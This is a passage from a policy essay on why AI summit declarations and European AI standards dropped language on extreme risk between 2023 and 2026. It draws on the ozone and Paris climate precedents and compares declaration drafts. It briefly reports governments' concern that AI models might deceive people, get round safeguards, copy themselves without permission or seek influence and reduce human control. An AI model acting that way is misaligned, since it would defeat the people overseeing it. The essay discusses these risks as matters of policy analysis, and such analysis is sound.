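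The time and money needed to take part keep people out even if nobody intends to exclude them. A non-profit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel. ETUC reported that JTC 21's draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and its draft on quality management more than 1,100. Someone who wants to defend a clause has to follow the meetings that deal with those comments. None of the newsletter's contributors could attend the international committee's meeting in Sydney in October 2025. In a survey published in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of 14 member states had no contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work.

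The EU helps pay these costs. According to the European Commission, the consumers' organisation receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and such funding covers most of what the four organisations spend. But these sums are for standards of every kind, not only those on AI, and the Commission concedes that the length of the process and a lack of skills remain obstacles.

Lack of time has a similar effect. In October 2025 the technical board asked JTC 21 to have small groups of "already active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts. This was a reasonable way to speed up the work, but it left the final drafting to people who already had the resources to take part. Some members objected, and the chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. The working group on risk management had also taken its catalogue of AI risks out of the main standard to make it a separate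 document. ETUC explained that the group had set earlier contributions aside to finish the main standard sooner and would resume work on the catalogue in 2026. ETUC doesn't mention any opposition to the catalogue. There may have been some, since the committee's work is confidential, but lack of time is enough to explain the delay.

Each influence needs its own remedy. Travel grants would not change a host's priorities, and publishing the names of employers would expose lobbying but not lower travel costs. The European Ombudsman examined a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to involve civil society more in the process. It also suggested ways for the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. Such openness would make the three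 influences easier to tell apart, even if it removed none of them.

### Expertise, and companies that ask for rules

The Commission has defended industry's role by saying that companies know how the technology works. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that an industry majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It later rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. Commission officials also blamed much of JTC 21's delay on a shortage of technical expertise, which makes it hard to argue for excluding engineers.

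Companies' technical expertise is a good reason to include them in drafting, but a weaker reason to let them outnumber everyone else. An engineer can measure how often a system makes errors for different groups of people. Deciding how many errors are acceptable is a political judgement, and the engineer's employer has an interest in the answer. The same is true of extreme risk, where developers know the most about what their models can do and would lose the most from a strict limit.

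Companies also do not always want the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory identified company representatives on the committee, and more than half came from European firms, in fields as different as telecoms and medical devices. Most of these European firms had only one person on the committee. A manufacturer that builds a product on someone else's model may want strict rules for the model's developer. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group responsible for risk management.

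The capture argument is weakest where developers have asked for rules on extreme risk. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. In 2025 Anthropic backed a California law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Sceptics reply that licensing can keep out smaller competitors, and that rules on future models place little burden on companies today. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A company can sincerely want rules on extreme risk while opposing rules that burden its present products. Its influence would then tend to remove the rules it opposes and leave warnings about catastrophe in place, which is the reverse of the pattern that Brakel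 complained of.

Other critics think safety organisations have captured the agenda. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and marginalised the people whom AI was already harming. If they were right, safety organisations had the same advantages that companies have elsewhere, because they were early, organised and well funded. Safety and rights groups do not always compete, though. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the dangers of advanced models, signed the letter defending rights in the EU code.

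This makes the view more credible as a general account, but less useful for blaming a single culprit. Whoever drafts a standard tends to include the risks they already worry about, so whether the gravest risks are left out depends on who drafts it.

### Telling an absence from a veto

On the least-willing-party view, an item is dropped after someone objects to it. If omissions instead follow from who drafts and who attends, an item can disappear even though no signatory would have refused it. Good evidence for this would be a case in which governments accepted a sentence in one text and soon afterwards signed another without it, although none of them had objected and the sentence would have burdened them no more than before.

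Omissions that result from attendance should also differ in timing, with most occurring before the first full draft. The contents should change when a new host or chair takes over, even if governments' positions stay the same. An item that is easy for all parties to accept should return once someone who cares about it gets a seat, but an item that a pivotal party opposes should stay out however many people attend.

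All of these tests are harder to interpret because a host that expects a powerful state to refuse a passage may never draft it, and outsiders can't tell this from a lack of interest. Records of whom the host consulted beforehand could distinguish the two explanations, but hosts rarely publish them. The view would be hard to defend if a drafting body gave outsiders full access from the start, along with the money to use it, and the same items were still left out.

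## The view that leaving disputes out is a sensible first step

Diplomats often defend an omission by saying that states should sign what everyone accepts now and come back for the rest later. On this view, a thin text is valuable because it leads to another meeting, gives officials the job of preparing for it, and leaves delegations with wording they have already accepted. A strong text that a leading power refuses to sign does this only for the states that agreed anyway.

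Defenders of this view can point to the New Delhi summit. The United States had refused to join the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. But according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it joined China, the EU and the other G7 countries in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which referred to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. At the same summit, the White House's Michael Kratsios said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings thinks the endorsement might still show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It might also show only that the declaration required very little.

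### Agreeing without agreeing on why

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that two sides can both accept because each can interpret it differently. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as some of the territories and Arab governments could read it as all of them. The Council passed the resolution unanimously, and the parties have argued about the missing word since.

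Climate negotiators have developed many techniques for getting past disputes. Biniaz (2016), in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, catalogued about thirty from her years of negotiating for the United States. Some split the difference between opposing views, and others were "optical fixes" that helped a government go along with a result. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* includes a less flattering account, in which "consider" is a "slippery word" used to delay decisions. The same verb can be a useful compromise or a way to stall, depending on whether anyone reopens the question later.

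The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different technique in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In an agreement of this kind, people agree on what to do and leave open why. Judges with rival theories of free speech can still agree that a newspaper may print a particular article. If they get stuck on a principle, they turn to something more specific. In the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, governments agreed that developed countries "should take the lead". IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance* notes that they disagreed on whether this was because of those countries' past emissions or their greater capabilities.

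Parties A and B from the earlier example could use this method. They will not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but both might want developers to report serious incidents, A because a near miss could be a sign of something worse and B because outages are expensive. The clause could pass without mentioning catastrophe. Anyone searching the text would then record extreme risk as left out, although the measure helps the people who fear it most. The method can't get the clause that B refused accepted, because B objected to the cost of complying.

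AI declarations mostly do the opposite, using phrases such as "trustworthy AI" that commit nobody to anything in particular. A defender of this approach could cite *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), which treats agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech as crucial to making constitutions, and argue that AI diplomacy is at a similar stage. But constitutions usually come with courts that decide over the years what the abstractions require, and the summits have no similar body to decide what "trustworthy" rules out.

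### What nobody can yet measure

Engineers have their own reason to wait, since a standard should not fix a method before anyone knows that it works. Suppose a standard let developers release any model that refuses 99 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Developers would train on the list, and models that answer the same requests when reworded would soon pass. Standards are slow to revise, so the mistake could last for years. The danger is real in AI. Brookings reports that participants in discussions in New Delhi repeatedly raised the difficulty of testing new capabilities when models saturate existing benchmarks, scoring so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart.

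ISO and IEC can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard when a subject is still developing. Committees must review these specifications within three years, compared with five for a full standard.

This is a good argument for leaving a disputed number out of a standard, but a much weaker one for leaving out the whole subject. A committee that cannot choose a test can still require developers to test for a danger, publish their method and say what result would stop a release. Leaving out what is hard to measure also skews which risks get covered. Brookings considers reliability against known capabilities easier to test, and unknown capabilities difficult to investigate. A committee that standardises only what it can measure will therefore deal with everyday failures first and loss of control last, even if every member is worried about loss of control.

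### From Vienna to Montreal

The best precedent for a first agreement that leaves disputes out is the one on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s governments were negotiating, but they disagreed about what to restrict. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays, as most of them had already done at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories room to increase output.

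The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left the dispute out. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and exchange data, but it set no limit on any gas and listed CFCs only in an annex of substances to study. It did allow for later protocols, and the conference also passed a resolution calling for talks on a CFC protocol, to finish in 1987 if possible. Those talks led to the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Later meetings turned the halving into a complete phase-out.

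Early in those thirty months, in May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The ozone hole is the usual explanation for Montreal, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insisted that it had not driven the talks, since scientists had not yet established its cause in 1987. He gave more weight to a 1986 international scientific assessment, which provided all the delegations with the same projections, and to informal workshops where they could discuss costs without defending a position.

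In the autumn of 1986, American producers, including DuPont, the largest, also came out in favour of some international limits. They expected the US government to regulate them anyway, and rules in the United States alone would have spared their European rivals. DuPont thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Members of Congress were also proposing trade restrictions on countries that did not adopt limits too.

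It is hard to say how much credit Vienna deserves for the Montreal treaty. The convention didn't take effect until September 1988, a year after the Montreal conference, so its legal obligations can't have produced the treaty. The resolution that set a date, and the meetings that followed, plausibly did. Without Vienna, the science and DuPont's change of mind might still have led to a treaty, but probably a later one.

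The protocol also succeeded partly because of its rules for change. A two-thirds majority that represents enough of the world's consumption can tighten the limits on gases already listed, and the new limits bind everyone. So one government can't keep an existing rule in place on its own, unlike in the joint decisions that Scharpf described.

AI shares some features with the CFC case. A few companies build most frontier models, just as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. AI also has a shared scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, according to Brookings, is clear about the gaps in its evidence.

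The differences are larger. Negotiators could agree to halve CFC consumption because it was measured in tonnes, but there is no unit for loss of control. Chemical companies that gave up CFCs could sell the replacements, while a developer that agrees not to build a more powerful model has no obvious replacement to sell. Governments also want powerful models for their armed forces, and they had little military interest in refrigerants. The easiest difference to fix is that no AI summit has adopted a resolution like Vienna's, which named a risk and set a target date for a binding text.

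### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The 2015 Paris climate agreement is a harder precedent for this view, because negotiators weakened a sentence to keep the United States in, and it has since left. On the last day of the talks, the French hosts released what they called the final draft. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue their own efforts. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" does not. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explained that American delegates apparently thought such a duty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses of Congress. They had no prospect of getting either.

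The US secretary of state, John Kerry, said the United States would not support the *Paris Agreement* (2015) unless "shall" was changed to "should", which is the word in the final text. *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015), a report from the scene, says that after two huddles on the floor of the hall, a clerk read out the change in a list of typographical errors.

People who were there disagree about whether this was a concession. The Americans said that "shall" had appeared in no earlier draft and was a clerical error. Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who led a group of countries that wanted strict divisions between rich and poor, told Friedman that the word was his group's "super red line" and that the United States gets what it wants. Raman and Chiew, in *The Paris Agreement and the last-minute 'technical corrections'*, call the corrections a ruse. If the American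 account is right, the drafters had given up the legal duty well before the final day. On either account, a pivotal party needed the corrected wording to join.

It brought just under nine years of American membership in the agreement's first ten. The United States approved the agreement in 2016, withdrew under the first Trump administration and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025). *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) notes that the United States has now left twice. No other country has left. For more than four of those nearly nine years, the American president had already announced a withdrawal.

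The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention on which the agreement rests, effective 27 February 2027, according to a 2026 United Nations notice. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that the country was officially absent from the November 2026 conference in Turkey, the second in a row it had missed. American lawmakers and governors attended anyway and promised that the country would return.

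Defenders can fairly reply that the United States might never have joined if the text had said "shall". A firmer commitment might not have lasted either, since the Senate approved the 1992 convention and the president is abandoning that too. Lederman quotes the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, who concluded that two decades of research had not definitively settled whether legal force matters.

The agreement also has a built-in next step, since governments must update their pledges every five years. The United States no longer has a pledge. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports a UN estimate that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if other countries keep theirs. That is 0.3°C more than the comparable estimate a year earlier, but less than the 3 to 3.5°C the UN projected around the time of the agreement. Some of the improvement since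 then is due to cheap solar and wind power rather than diplomacy.

Negotiations on fossil fuels show how slow the method can be. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its annual conferences did not agree to reduce coal power until 2021, or to move away from fossil fuels in general until 2023. In November 2026 the hosts proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They wanted a stronger text, and this time they preferred no text to another weak one.

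### Starting small instead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for the reverse order, in which a few committed states start an agreement and admit others later, because this makes the agreement deeper. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, presents a simplified version of their model. Eleven states are ranked from state 1, the keenest to cut pollution, to state 11, the least keen. Members choose one rule for all by majority vote. If all eleven belong, they choose the rule state 6 prefers. If only the first five belong, they choose state 3's much stricter rule, and the others can join when they are ready to accept it. So wide membership can weaken a rule even when no state has the veto that Underdal's law assumes.

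Some evidence for this comes from trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, found that both were deepest when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, their effect on trade shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. But other things changed over those decades too, including a general fall in tariffs that left less for either body to achieve.

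Gilligan objects that the trade-off comes from assuming that every state must follow the same rule. If two states want clean water and a third does not much care, the first two gain nothing by loosening their own limits to attract the third, which only wants a looser limit for itself. In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the treaty.

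| Who joins | Proposer emits | Each of the other three keen states emits | Reluctant state emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The four keen states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.5 |
| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.2 |

When the reluctant state joins, the three keen states make deeper cuts in exchange for its reduction, so the treaty with more members is also the deeper one. But this result depends on a rule that no treaty forms in a given round if any invited state refuses. Without that rule, the reluctant state would do better to stay out and benefit from everyone else's cuts. Gilligan admits that the rule is a limitation, since real treaties seldom need every relevant state to join.

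How well the reply applies to AI depends on the risk. Pollution adds up, so even a partial cut by a reluctant state helps. A model that anyone can download is equally useful to a terrorist wherever it was released, so an agreement that lets one country keep lax rules may achieve little. Giving countries different obligations makes more sense for reporting incidents or testing models, where each extra country adds something. It suits technical standards least, because a standard is meant to be the same everywhere. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can return in cases like that.

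Both sides can cite the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption, and it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. This fits Gilligan's argument. But China and India stayed out at first and joined only after the members had created a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change, which is closer to the sequence that Downs and colleagues recommend.

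An AI coalition would struggle to reach a comparable share of frontier development without both the United States and China. A group that includes both may have few members, but it still has to settle the widest disagreement.

### Whether there is time

Leaving disputes to later rounds works only if the problem doesn't change much in the meantime. The ozone negotiators were fast, and they still needed thirty months to get from a text without limits to one with limits. More than three years have passed since the Bletchley summit, and models have changed so much that evaluators can learn little about current ones from 2023 tests. If climate diplomacy is the better comparison, the second step could take decades.

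Defenders answer that detailed rules soon go out of date when a technology changes fast, so it is better to avoid them and build bodies that can revise the rules. They also point out that the choice was often between a thin text and none. Finally, they argue that governments that already have a forum, known counterparts and a shared scientific report can act within months if a warning comes. The ozone talks support this last point, since the meetings were already running when the evidence improved.

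Waiting to address disputed risks works when those risks give a clear warning and leave time to act on it. The ozone layer could also recover over several decades once emissions fell. But a sceptical government might not accept that a risk is real until someone has released an engineered virus or people have irreversibly lost control of an AI system. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for the highest-stakes risks, unless smaller incidents persuade the sceptics first.

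### When omitted items should come back

If leaving disputes out is a first step, the missing items should return in later rounds of the same process, with roughly the same governments taking part. Softened verbs should become firmer, and subjects that drafters left out because nobody could measure them should reappear once usable tests exist. If an item instead returns in a separate text among a few like-minded governments, such as the small-coalition statements of 2026, that would support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument more than the first-step view.

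Defenders of this prediction can always ask for more time. Ozone limits returned within three years and wording on coal after nearly thirty, and a defender could cite either delay as normal. The direction of change is a better guide than the length of the delay. If the process is working, each new text should keep what the last one contained and add to it. If an item appears in the first declaration but is gone from the third or fourth, the parties have moved backward.

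## Is extreme risk what gets dropped? AI summit declarations from 2023 to 2026

The summit texts lost most of their language on extreme risk in Paris, a year before the New Delhi summit that Brakel complained about. The declarations are useful for testing the rival explanations because many of the same governments signed a text on the same subject at each summit, and drafts of three of them became public. But the comparison is imperfect, because the host changed every time, the guest list grew, and the United States changed presidents three weeks before the Paris summit.

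### Counting the words

The table counts three words in the official texts, with "human rights" for comparison. Seoul has two rows because the leaders and their ministers issued separate documents. The counts include section headings and names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not titles, footnotes or lists of signatories. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The EU signed all five texts but is not counted as a country.

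| Text | Countries | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Catastrophic" | "Human rights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Length does not explain the zeros, because the New Delhi declaration is longer than the one the leaders issued in Seoul.

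Word counts can still be misleading. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text, uses "safety" four times: once in the name of the Bletchley summit, once in praise of earlier cooperation, once in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and once in a list of subjects for "a global reflection". Only the last use looks ahead. The text's single use of "risk" concerns "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The Seoul ministers never used "catastrophic" but wrote the fullest account of extreme risk in the series.

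### Bletchley: "dangerous" goes, "catastrophic" stays

The British government circulated a draft of the first declaration about two weeks before the summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted several passages from the 16 October version in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The table shows some of them beside the published text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

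| Draft | Final |
|---|---|
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

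The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted passages and never in the final declaration. The draft also ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks from frontier AI. The final text describes them as "substantial risks" that "may arise", without ranking them.

The wording on loss of control changed the most. The draft described AI systems with something like ambitions of their own, while the final wording could apply to an ordinary malfunction. The risk was renamed rather than deleted, and Milligan and Deutsch do not report who asked for the change. The European Commission probably didn't, because it wanted the agreed approach to cover the loss of control over advanced systems.

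The pattern fits the least-willing-party view, because the drafters softened the risk that experts disagree about most. But a careful editor might have made the same change for accuracy. Many researchers in 2023 would have rejected the suggestion that AI systems seek influence, and "alignment" is the field's own term for making a system do what people intend.

The sentence about catastrophic harm stayed in, with "significant" changed to "serious". The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU accepted it, so the later omissions can't be explained by saying that such governments would never sign one.

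### Seoul: a promise with a date

In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It discusses risk in general terms and supports networks between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries were setting up to test advanced models. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

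The ministers described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify risk thresholds, the levels at which these dangers would be severe if developers took no precautions. One threshold might be a test result showing that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

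The British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), announced that 27 nations "commit to work together". The ministers' own wording was weaker. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals". Still, their statement was the closest the summits came to the resolution that followed the Vienna Convention on ozone. It named the dangers and set a date for proposals, though not for a treaty.

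China was in Seoul for the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted. The most specific text on extreme risk therefore came from a group without one of the two leading AI powers, as the least-willing-party view would predict. But nothing shows that the thresholds kept China out. China also did not sign the leaders' declaration, which has no thresholds but promises to promote "democratic values". Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* found the reason unclear and suggested that China might have been wary of rules it saw as centred on the West.

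France and India, the hosts of the next two summits, both joined the threshold promise.

### Paris: a text that had shrunk by the end of January

The Paris statement has the best-documented drafting history of the four. The European Commission showed drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted what it called the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

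Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the adopted text with an undated early draft. In the draft, the participants "committed to a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, the best known of which were the AI companies' promises to write safety frameworks. In the final text, they only "note" those commitments. Hersey also reported that the final text no longer mentioned the work of the safety institutes' network.

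A leaked draft helps to date both changes. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, published the complete draft, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. Allwork.Space (2025) carried a report that Reuters had seen a version with the same date. The leaked draft already uses the word "note" and does not mention the network, so the early draft is almost certainly older.

| Version | Company commitments | Safety institutes' network | Existing work on AI governance |
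|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft, probably January | "clear monitoring" | Apparently included | Not public |
| 30 January | "note" | Absent | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| 7 February, EU copy | "note" | Absent | "worked towards a mapping" |
| 11 February, final | "note" | Absent | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |

The last column shows why dates should not be relied on too heavily. The EU's copy of 7 February, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a sentence found in neither the previous draft nor the later text. Either the hosts changed the sentence and changed it back, or two versions were in circulation at once. The "mapping" probably refers to the summit's working group on governance. That group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology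 companies and ten civil-society groups for seven months, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The final text leaves out that brief mention of its work.

Other subjects shrank along with extreme risk. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that the drafters had scaled back on human rights, job protection and the environment. The AI Action Summit's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) quotes the declaration as promising to protect fundamental freedoms and promote social justice, but the adopted text has neither phrase, so the quotation seems to come from an older draft.

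The Seoul promise on thresholds is missing from the final Paris statement and from every public draft, including the one dated 30 January. It may have been deleted from an unpublished draft or never brought up for decision. France had signed the promise to prepare proposals for its own summit, then published a statement without mentioning them or asking for more time.

### A reluctant host or a reluctant superpower?

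France, the host, had little interest in catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed them as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. France wanted the summit to focus on adoption and investment, and it announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, observed that inviting more than 100 countries helped to attract money but made consensus much harder.

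The programme followed the same priorities as the statement, without any foreign government needing to object. The companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris had no slot to report on them, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes presentations on security threats that participants had hastily organised in hotels around the city.

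According to the same RUSI commentary, *The Times* reported on the summit's first day that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations.

The final statement omits existential risk but includes an observatory on AI's energy use, a commitment to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet", and a reference to the UN General Assembly. If France had been writing to suit the United States, it would presumably have dropped the environment and the UN as well. Existential risk was already absent on 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office. The United States refused to sign the final statement. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

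This sequence supports the view that omissions depend on who writes the draft, but it doesn't settle the matter. Trump had won the election in November 2024, so French officials had time to anticipate his government's objections, and the Americans may have stated them weeks before the press found out. France may also have made a single concession and chosen the easiest one. A host that thinks extreme risk is science fiction gives up nothing by leaving it out, but dropping sustainability would have meant abandoning its own theme. Both theories would then be partly right, since an objection from one powerful state is enough when nobody who controls the draft wants to defend the item.

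Britain's refusal to sign fits poorly with the least-willing-party view. Omitting contentious matters is supposed to keep signatories, but by Britain's account it was why Britain refused. A government spokesman said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Britain may have had other reasons too. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's safety institute, told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the United States did.

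The signatures provide another test. Of the 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration, 23 also signed in Paris, including China, France, India and the EU. (The other six were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States.) All 23 had accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier and could have repeated it with little difficulty. The EU governments also had three meetings where they could ask for it. Their written comments aren't public, so some of them may have asked, but if so, they didn't insist.

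The official list of signatories has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice. MLex (2025) reported 58 signatory countries, while *The Paris AI Summit* (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green) gives the correct figure of 57.

### New Delhi: what the United States could sign

Any bargaining over India's declaration was over by 10 February 2026, well before it was published. An EU document register lists the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) in mid-January, when the Commission was preparing to join the talks. The next record is the restricted draft of 10 February. Between that draft and the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted, the drafters corrected some spelling and grammar and filled in the list of endorsers. A copy of 13 February, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), is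 equally close to the final text.

Some of the wording changed before the 10 February draft. In 2025 India announced seven themes for the summit, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The corresponding headings in the draft are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". By some accounts, the declaration's voluntary platform, the "Trusted AI Commons", was also once called the "AI Safety Commons". No public draft uses that name, so any such change must also have come before 10 February.

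Somebody else's reluctance, or India's expectation of it, explains these changes better than indifference on the host's part. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reported that the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw spoke at the summit of finding "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and of putting human safety at the heart of AI. A government whose minister says this in public has no obvious reason of its own to keep "safety" and "risk" out of the whole declaration.

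The three conditions that *The Times* attributed to the Americans in 2025 point the same way.

| Reported American condition | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of existential risk | Met | Met |
| No mention of environmental effects | Not met | Mostly met; the text covers energy efficiency and demand for natural resources |
| No mention of the United Nations | Not met | Met |
| Did the United States sign? | No | Yes |

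The New Delhi text also drops diversity and inclusivity, the other reported American objections in Paris. This is only circumstantial evidence of American influence, because nobody has published a record of what American negotiators asked India for. But the declaration is about as strong as a government with those objections would accept, as the least-willing-party view predicts.

The United States can't explain every omission. "Human rights" also disappeared, along with gender equality, information integrity and the Paris aim of avoiding market concentration. The 87 countries on the list include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, none of which signed in Paris. Any of them might have resisted wording on rights, or India might have left it out to avoid an argument. In Tsebelis's terms, the larger group included new players whose objections the old group did not "absorb". China had accepted "human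 rights" in Paris, so it seems a less likely cause.

Britain and every other Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It has a short section on secure AI, but the measures are voluntary and the declaration never mentions national security. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier because it said too little about national security, so that now looks less like a firm condition for Britain's support.

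Published totals of supporters for the New Delhi declaration differ mainly because countries kept joining after its release on 21 February, too late to affect the wording. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations at release. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

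### New names for the institutes

The bodies that the early summits had encouraged were also dropping "safety" from their names. Within days of the Paris summit, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and CSIS reported widespread rumours that the American institute would follow. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' international network, which the Paris drafters had already left out of the summit's declaration, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December.

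The British case shows that removing a word from an institute's name need not end its work on that subject. When the UK government announced the new name, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore dropped some social harms but kept some of the highest-stakes risks. RUSI quotes Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

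"Security" also has a narrower ordinary meaning than "safety" because it suggests an attacker, such as a terrorist who misuses a model or a spy who steals one. Loss of control has no attacker, unless the AI system itself counts as one. Replacing "safe" with "secure" can therefore keep misuse in the text while making loss of control easier to overlook. In New Delhi, the signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" without stating what the systems should be secure against, so the text may not cover even misuse.

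### The case for a wider agenda

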